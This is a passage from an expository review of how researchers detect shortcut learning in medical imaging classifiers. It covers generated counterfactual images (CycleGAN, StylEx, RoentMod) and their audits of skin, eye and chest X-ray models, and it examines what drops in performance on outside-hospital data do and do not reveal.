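Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this number and G to lower it. If the discriminator gives a translated X-ray a 10% chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9, or −0.11. If G improves until that chance is 90%, the term falls to log 0.1, or −2.30.

With this loss alone, G could turn each uninfected patient into a completely different infected one and still fool the discriminator. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss,

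average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|,

where the bars stand for the total difference between two images, pixel by pixel. This penalises the generators when a round trip does not restore the original image. The two losses together should produce the same patient with only the differences between the sets changed.

Neither formula includes a disease classifier, so the translated images show how the two sets differ but not which differences a classifier uses. Suppose the emergency X-rays at the invented wrist hospital have slightly darker edges as well as the letter E. A CycleGAN trained to turn unfractured wrists into fractured ones would tend to add both, because the discriminator can use the absence of either to detect a translated image. A person comparing the images would probably notice the letter, even if the fracture detector used only the edges.

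In their COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues ran the classifier on the translated images as an extra check. A changed diagnosis shows that the translation altered something the classifier uses, but not which of the several changes was responsible. To identify that change, the team had to edit images by hand.

### Steering the generator with the classifier

In the second design, the generator learns from the classifier's output. One version is Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, whose formulas *DISSECT* (2021) sets out. The generator receives an image and a target score. As in CycleGAN, training penalises it for unrealistic images and for changes it cannot undo. A further penalty applies when the classifier's score for the new image misses the target. For a target t and an actual score s, this penalty is

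t × log(t / s) + (1 − t) × log((1 − t) / (1 − s)).

If the target is 0.95 and the classifier outputs 0.05, the penalty is 2.65. If the classifier outputs 0.95, the penalty is zero. The classifier does not change during this training, so the generator can reduce the penalty only by altering something the classifier responds to. This makes the second design directly relevant to what a model uses.

But the generator can still make irrelevant changes. In the original version, the discriminator compared each altered image with real images that the classifier had scored at the target level. If high-scoring moles happened to have less hair around them, the generator would learn to remove hair even if the classifier ignored hair. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) fixed this by comparing altered images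 with real images of any score. Three people worked on both this paper and the COVID-19 study.

### Pink skin

DeGrave and colleagues audited five skin cancer classifiers. Two were phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The third, ModelDerm, was an academic model whose later version had European approval. The fourth was a smaller copy of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition, and the fifth, DeepDerm, was a reproduction of the Stanford network from the ruler story. For each classifier, the team trained one generator on dermatoscope images from ISIC and another on ordinary photographs. Training each of the ten took between a week and a month.

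For each of 192 lesions, the generators made one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared the versions without knowing how each had been classified or by which classifier. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, to which the dermatologists could still add. At about half an hour per 20 pairs, the 960 pairs would have taken each dermatologist around 24 hours.

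Some of the features were reassuring because dermatologists use them too. A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it almost always pushed the score towards cancer, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which it had never been trained on. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, more colours or a blue-white veil over the lesion.

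The unexpected features were mostly in the surrounding skin:

- A pink tint across the image made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. For the competition model, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in up to 42% of pairs.
- More visible skin grooves made Scanoma and ModelDerm lean towards benign.
- Hair usually went with benign predictions in dermatoscope images, but sometimes with malignant ones in photographs.
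- Darker surrounding skin in photographs went with malignant predictions for all five.

To test the effect of tint, the team shifted the colours of 20,260 real ISIC images by a fixed amount and ran the classifiers again. The scores moved in the directions that the generated images had suggested, by as much as 0.17 on average for DeepDerm. This edit did not depend on a generator, so it is good evidence that the classifiers respond to colour balance. The team could not do the same for grooves or hair because no reliable tool existed for changing them alone.

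The pink tint is a stronger example of discovery by an explanation tool than most of the saliency map cases. The dermatologists named it without a list of suspected factors, and the proof came afterwards. A co-author, Roxana Daneshjou, also told Stanford HAI that the aim was to find out which factors in an image might affect a model's decisions, which suggests an open search. However, the study lacks evidence that the tint is a shortcut in the strict sense. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that it comes from differences in how clinics took or processed their images, but they did not measure whether pinker training images were more often benign. The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023.

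The finding about darker skin is less of a discovery, because an earlier study had already shown that such classifiers do worse on dark skin. The generated images suggested a possible reason, but could not show whether the classifiers were reacting to skin tone or dim lighting.

### Eyeliner and anaemia

At Google, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the changes in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They used StylEx, a generator introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021). StylEx converts an image into a long list of numbers, appends the classifier's score and rebuilds the image from them. It is trained to make the rebuilt image match the original and get the same score from the classifier, which makes the numbers more likely to represent features that matter to the classifier. Ideally, each number controls one visible attribute.

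Software then raises and lowers each number separately and records how the classifier's score changes. It keeps the numbers that most often change the score by more than 0.15, and discards any that raise it on some images and lower it on others. For each remaining number, the team animated a real image with only that attribute changing. According to Google Research's summary of the same title, the classifier stays frozen throughout, so the method can also examine an existing model.

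Lang and colleagues applied this to eight tasks using photographs of the front of the eye and of the retina, and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists viewed the animations, described what was changing and suggested why it might help the classifier. Some attributes were textbook signs, such as an enlarged heart in abnormal chest X-rays, which showed that the method could find features already known to matter.

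One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye. Its score rose as blood vessels in the white of the eye became fainter, which made medical sense, but also as eyeliner became thicker and denser. Thicker, denser eyeliner also raised the classifier's score for female sex, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel therefore proposed that the classifier was using make-up as a proxy for the patient's sex and age.

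Eyeliner fits the definition of a shortcut well, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone suspected it beforehand. But after identifying it, the team did not paint eyeliner onto real photographs or compare errors in patients with and without it. They had also trained the classifier to predict extra variables, such as sex and age, to look for confounding. Brown and colleagues' experiments with age showed that training a model to predict a second variable can make its shared features encode that variable more strongly. A classifier trained only on haemoglobin might therefore rely less on make-up.

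The team tested its hypotheses mainly by comparing them with published research, checking the extra outputs and looking at the make-up of the datasets, and left the rest to future studies. Testing matters because a panel can find a plausible reason for almost any result. In a model that predicted race from chest X-rays, collarbones higher in the frame made the model less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, since bedside X-rays show the collarbones higher and Black patients are in hospital more often. It then pointed out that White patients were over-represented among the training X-rays taken from the front, the view used at the bedside. That explanation may well be correct, but the panel proposed it only after its first one had failed.

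The paper on the chest X-ray abnormality model is inconsistent about exposure. Its results section reports that darker, over-exposed images raised the model's score, but its abstract and discussion attribute the effect to under-exposure, which makes an X-ray lighter. The panel's explanation, that bedside X-rays of sicker patients vary more in exposure, would fit either version.

### Adding a disease with a text prompt

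Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe *RoentMod* as a tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray in response to a prompt such as "right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung). It partly covers the X-ray with random noise, then removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. The team used it to test whether a model's score for one disease rises when the X-ray shows a different one. Somebody has to name the feature before RoentMod can add it, so the method is closer to a controlled edit than to a search.

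First, two radiology readers examined 800 edited images, 400 each, without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images for six conditions, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, which the team dropped. The readers saw no unedited X-rays, so it is unclear how many real images they would have called artificial. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) reports a stricter comparison, in which eye specialists could hardly tell generated images from real ones.

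More seriously, RoentMod often added diseases nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), which is medically reasonable, but it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions.

The team then compared the scores of four existing models on normal X-rays and on their edited versions. To make the models comparable, they converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores across the whole dataset. Every model scored the edited X-rays higher for diseases that the prompt had not mentioned. ElixrB, a large general-purpose X-ray model from Google, was especially sensitive when predicting pneumonia or oedema, with shifts of 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, reacted least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

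Unrequested enlarged hearts can explain only part of this, because Cooke and colleagues report median shifts and, apart from the oedema edits, no more than half of the images had an unrequested enlarged heart. But each edited X-ray has also passed through a generator, as well as gaining a new finding. A sham edit, with a prompt for a normal X-ray, would show how much passing through the generator matters. Cooke and colleagues report no such control, although they acknowledge that the edits may include changes too subtle for people to see. Nauta and colleagues had included a check of this kind when they painted artificial skin over random ovals.

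The team also trained a model on 136,000 synthetic images and X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real NIH images.

| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
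| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | – |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The improvement is real for most findings, but it may not come from removing shortcuts. On the NIH images, the largest gains were for oedema and hernia, the rarest of these findings in the real data, with 268 and 191 examples among 64,628 X-rays. The synthetic images added thousands of examples of each, which alone could raise the AUC. The underlying generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the synthetic images also carried information from that collection, and the MIMIC-CXR column is not a fully external test.

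The new model's scores for unrelated diseases mostly stopped rising when the team repeated the editing test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was trained on images from the same generator. Those images also made the model tend to underestimate other diseases when one was present, because each prompt had added only one finding. This could be dangerous for a patient with two diseases.

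### Changes that come from the generator

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that generated changes can be misleading. They trained CycleGANs to convert one type of brain MRI scan into another. Half of the original scans contained tumours, and they varied the share with tumours in the target set from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, a separate classifier found tumours in more of the translated scans. The generator learned to remove tumours when the target set had none and to add them when every target scan had one. This behaviour is intended when studying how two datasets differ, but it would be a mistake to treat such changes as evidence of what another model uses.

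A counterfactual image may also contain changes that viewers can't see. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. Black dots on a white roof disappeared from the map, which looked plain grey at that spot, but reappeared exactly in the reconstructed photograph. The generator had encoded the details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern because the photograph had to be reconstructed from it.

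A classifier could respond to such a hidden pattern while a person attributes its response to the visible marker or tint. The risk is probably greater when a classifier guides the generator, because training then rewards any change that moves the score, visible or not. Chu and colleagues did not test disease classifiers, so their work does not establish how often this happens. They found that ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the hidden information, so rerunning the classifier on compressed images would be a simple precaution.

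*Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) reports that CycleGANs retrained with identical settings can give the same tumour a very different appearance. DeGrave and colleagues also retrained their skin generators to check for this problem, and found that the same attributes changed. They compared the benign version of each lesion with the malignant version, not with the original photograph, so any distortion common to all generated images should cancel out. Neither precaution rules out a hidden pattern, which is why the colour shift on real images matters.

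### Changes that nobody can name

StylEx partly addresses the problem of several features changing at once by showing them one at a time. The older method finds only one way to change the prediction, as *DISSECT* points out, so a striking change could hide a second shortcut. But one of StylEx's numbers may still control more than one feature, especially if two features usually occur together in the training images.

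Even an isolated change is of little use until somebody recognises it. Lang and colleagues report that some of their animations showed a change that the experts could not describe or explain. Such a change could be a shortcut, but it would be only a first clue. The skin audit has a related limitation, since it ranked features by how often dermatologists mentioned them. A faint change with a large effect on the score would rank low or not appear.

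Generated images may also be poor at revealing separate objects. DeepDerm uses the same training data as the Stanford network, so the audit could have checked the ruler story, but DeGrave and colleagues do not mention rulers when they discuss influential features. This does not refute the story, because they caution that their analysis provides little information about features that are rare in the images they examined, such as coloured patches. A generator that has to keep each picture close to the original may also be more likely to darken a mole than to add a ruler beside it.

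## What does failure on outside data reveal, and what does it miss?

Saliency maps and counterfactual images help only when a person recognises what they show. An external test doesn't require this, because it measures whether a model's performance falls on labelled images from another hospital. But performance can fall for reasons other than a shortcut, and the test misses shortcuts that work equally well at both hospitals.

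### How often performance falls

The broadest count comes from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), which reviewed 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. The studies tested 86 algorithms on outside data, and performance fell for 70 of them (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, including 21 that lost at least 0.10. Another 40 changed by less than 0.05 and four improved by at least 0.05, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

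A small drop in a single study means little, because the outside test sets were usually smaller and chance alone would lower about half the scores. But drops of at least 0.10 outnumbered rises of that size by 21 to 1, which chance can't explain. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, including the size of the training dataset and the number of hospitals that supplied it. So the review shows that large drops are common, but not how many came from shortcuts.

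Later reviews are narrower. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies published from 2022 to mid-2025 and included six, all of CT or MRI. In the four that reported AUCs for both internal and external tests, the external AUC was 0.01 to 0.04 lower. Four studies are too few to show that the problem has eased. A meta-analysis, *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, suggests that the gap has widened for one task, predicting whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026, while external AUCs tended to fall.

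### Drops with other causes

One of the six studies in the 2025 review tested a detector of neck fractures on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity hardly changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans may explain the drop. If age is the cause, the detector should also raise more false alarms among older patients at the original hospital. Researchers can check the effect of disease severity in the same way, by comparing patients with equally severe disease at the two hospitals to see whether the performance gap remains.

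Researchers sometimes find a factor associated with a model's performance but still can't tell whether it is a shortcut. *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis* examined models that detect inflammation at the root tip in X-rays from two centres, and found that performance was associated with root-canal fillings and other restorations. Patients at one centre may have had more dental work. But dentists treat this inflammation with root-canal fillings, so a filling could also be a shortcut, much like a chest drain.

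A model trained at the new hospital is a useful benchmark for the outside model, because its performance shows how difficult that hospital's images are. AuntMinnie's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* reports this comparison for networks that classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal.

| Training images | AUC on NIH images | AUC on Rhode Island Hospital images |
|---|---|---|
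| NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Rhode Island Hospital | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The Rhode Island network's AUC fell by 0.105 on the NIH images. A network of the same design trained on NIH images scored only 0.900 there, so 0.060 of the drop reflects harder images or poorer labels, and the remaining 0.045 reflects training elsewhere. The NIH network's AUC rose by 0.024 on the Rhode Island images but was still 0.036 below the local network's. Comparing against a local network is an imperfect benchmark because that network's score may itself depend on local shortcuts.

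Differences in labelling rules can lower a model's AUC at a new hospital even if the model's ability hasn't changed. As with the mislabelled pneumothorax images, wrong labels pull the AUC towards 0.5. If 20% of the new hospital's positive labels are wrong, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 will have a measured AUC of 0.82. If radiologists relabel a sample from both hospitals by the same rules, a gap caused by labelling should close, while one caused by a shortcut would remain.

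It is harder to tell whether a model failed because of image processing or because of a shortcut. An experimenter can reprocess the original hospital's images to look like the new hospital's and run the model again. If performance falls, processing matters, but unfamiliar contrast can confuse even a model that never used contrast as a clue. In *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, for example, mean AUC fell from 0.801 in internal tests to 0.719 across datasets. When the researchers used only the region around the lesion as input, the external AUC of one type of network rose from 0.666 to 0.805. This could mean that the rest of the image contained a shortcut, or that the lesion was too small in the full image.

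Performance can also fall over time at the original hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a narrative review, lists new equipment, software updates and new treatments among the causes. Testing the model on recent images from that hospital would show whether changes over time, rather than the change of site, explain a drop on outside data.

An explanation of why a model fails at a new hospital has to predict which patients it will get wrong. Finding a difference between the hospitals isn't enough, because hospitals nearly always differ. Yang and colleagues tested for differences in how common each disease was and in the images themselves, and every distribution they compared across datasets differed significantly.

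### The direction of the errors

If disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model that uses the hospital as a shortcut should do well on A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, and badly on A's healthy patients and B's diseased ones.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in *When More is Less*. They trained models for nine labels on four public collections of chest X-rays, using one or two collections at a time. They then tested each model on two hospitals and recorded its accuracy in the worst of the four groups. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the model had then trained on images from both test hospitals. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the groups that the shortcut would classify correctly and fell in the others.

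This evidence is more specific than a drop in AUC, but accuracy depends on a threshold. Adding a hospital with little disease can make a model less likely to report disease at any hospital, which would also lower accuracy for diseased patients. Many of these models already missed those patients (the median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 0.16). When the team removed healthy patients to make the disease equally common at both hospitals, worst-group accuracy improved in 45 of the 47 cases. This is what one would expect if the models had used the hospital to predict disease, but removing healthy patients also makes a model more likely to report disease, which could explain the improvement.

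Even after balancing, only 33 of those 45 models beat the model trained at a single hospital, which complicates the usual advice to train on data from more hospitals. But Zech and colleagues' joint pneumonia model did better at Indiana than either single-hospital model, so the extra variety can outweigh the new shortcut. Compton and colleagues found that whether it does depends on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart, but often hurt their detection of pneumonia, which is harder to see.

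### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

Testing a model on outside data can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut's link with the diagnosis changes. The link usually changes when the shortcut is a hospital's metal marker, because another hospital uses different markers. Chest drains, however, remain linked to collapsed lungs because doctors everywhere use them as treatment.

Suppose one model, the drain model, flags every patient who has a chest drain and ignores the lungs. Another, the lung model, ignores drains and detects 90% of large lung collapses and 60% of small ones, with false alarms in 10% of patients without a collapsed lung. The first hospital has 100 patients with a collapsed lung, of whom 80 have a large collapse and a drain, and 20 have a small collapse and no drain. The second hospital has 200 patients with a collapsed lung. All 80 with a large collapse have a drain, as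 do 70 of the 120 with a small one. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 5% have a drain at the first hospital and 6% at the second.

| | Drain model | Lung model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases detected, first hospital | 80 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| AUC, first hospital | 0.875 | 0.87 |
| Cases detected, second hospital | 150 of 200 | 144 of 200 |
| AUC, second hospital | 0.845 | 0.81 |
| Untreated cases detected, second hospital | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

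The drain model's score drops by only 0.03 in the external test, which Yu and colleagues would count as little or no change in their review. The lung model's score drops by 0.06 because the second hospital has more small collapses. Anyone judging by the external test would choose the drain model, even though it misses every untreated patient.

The drain model gives a yes/no score, so its AUC depends only on how much more common drains are among patients with a collapsed lung than among the others. The difference is 75 percentage points at the first hospital and 69 at the second. A test would need a group of patients in which that difference is close to zero to expose the shortcut, such as patients X-rayed before any treatment.

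Real models are less extreme, but the gap between patients with and without drains persisted when researchers tested models trained on Stanford images on the NIH collection. DeGrave and colleagues likewise warn that an external test alone may not reveal a bad COVID-19 detector, because a shortcut may be present in both the internal and external data.

Better performance on outside data can also be misleading. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes two possible explanations from Yu and colleagues. The outside images may show unusually clear cases, or they may contain a marker or printed text that reveals the diagnosis. In the study with the largest rise in performance, the outside images were a public set of breast ultrasounds showing very straightforward cases.

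A model's overall score can also stay steady on outside data while its performance worsens for one group of patients. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other collections combined. Models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also had a higher AUC on the outside data, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, models with more equal error rates on MIMIC-CXR tended to have less equal ones on the outside data.

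A model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without disease wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate. On images from Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. An external test would reveal this difference only if researchers calculated error rates separately by sex. Even then, they would have to rule out other possible causes of the increase, such as less obvious disease among the women in Boston.

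### Estimating the drop without outside data

Many developers have no images from another hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, estimated the external AUC from the original data alone. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each image, leaving only the mix of brightness values, and trained a new model on the result. They assumed that anything this model learned was specific to the hospital and subtracted it:

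estimated external AUC = internal AUC − (AUC after shuffling − 0.5).

The team used 13 datasets, including heart tracings (ECGs), lung sounds and hospital notes as well as images. They shuffled the words and letters in the notes. The table shows five of the 11 comparisons.

| Training data | Internal AUC | AUC after shuffling | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 (CheXpert) |
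| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 (MIMIC-CXR) |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 (CheXpert) |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 (Toronto hospitals) |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 (a Russian collection) |

On average, the internal AUC overstated the external AUC by 0.20, and the estimate understated it by 0.04. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the second figure, and the average absolute error is about 0.05. Guessing the average external AUC, 0.68, every time would have given an average absolute error of about 0.06. Nobody could have known that average in advance, but the comparison suggests that the method predicts the typical drop better than it identifies which models' AUCs will fall most.

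The method also subtracts real signs of disease if they survive shuffling. This probably explains the ECG result, since thickened heart muscle, one of the two diagnoses, tends to produce larger voltages. The assumption that only shortcuts survive shuffling was more accurate for most of the datasets. Models trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled outside data, so most of what they had learned was specific to the original datasets. But this shows only that those signals were available. The ordinary model, which could also use shapes, may have relied on something else.

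Training on MIMIC-CXR and NIH together gave a lower AUC on CheXpert (0.69) than training on MIMIC-CXR alone (0.73). This agrees with Compton's finding that adding data from a second hospital can make a model worse, although the combined dataset was also less than half the size of the MIMIC-CXR one.

Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any bias that leaves the mix of brightness values unchanged. A chest drain covers so few pixels that it would probably have little effect on that mix, so the method is likely to miss the drain shortcut, as an external test does.

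### From a drop to a proof

An external test is most useful as a first clue that a model relies on a shortcut, and its value depends on which hospital supplies the data. A hospital with different equipment can expose a shortcut based on the scanner, while one that X-rays patients earlier in their treatment can expose a shortcut based on drains. A single test at a similar hospital may expose neither.

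The drop in performance does not show which feature the model relied on, but comparing results from several hospitals can narrow the search. If the hypothetical wrist fracture detector fails at three hospitals whose machines print no letter but works at a fourth that prints an E on its emergency X-rays, the letter becomes a strong candidate, though someone must first notice which machines print it.

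To prove that a model relies on a feature, researchers have to control how that feature and the diagnosis occur together. Zech and colleagues did this by moving pneumonia cases between hospitals, and Dhont and colleagues by swapping the sources of COVID-19 images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes the general design, which reverses an association from the training data in the test data. One of its examples uses CheXpert images, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis and the patient's sex as the confounder.

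Researchers can apply the same idea to a finished model, without retraining it, by choosing test patients in whom the usual association is reversed. For a pneumothorax detector, they would test untreated patients with a collapsed lung and patients who have a drain for some other reason. If the model consistently scores the second group higher, ordinary differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain it, especially if all the patients come from the same one.
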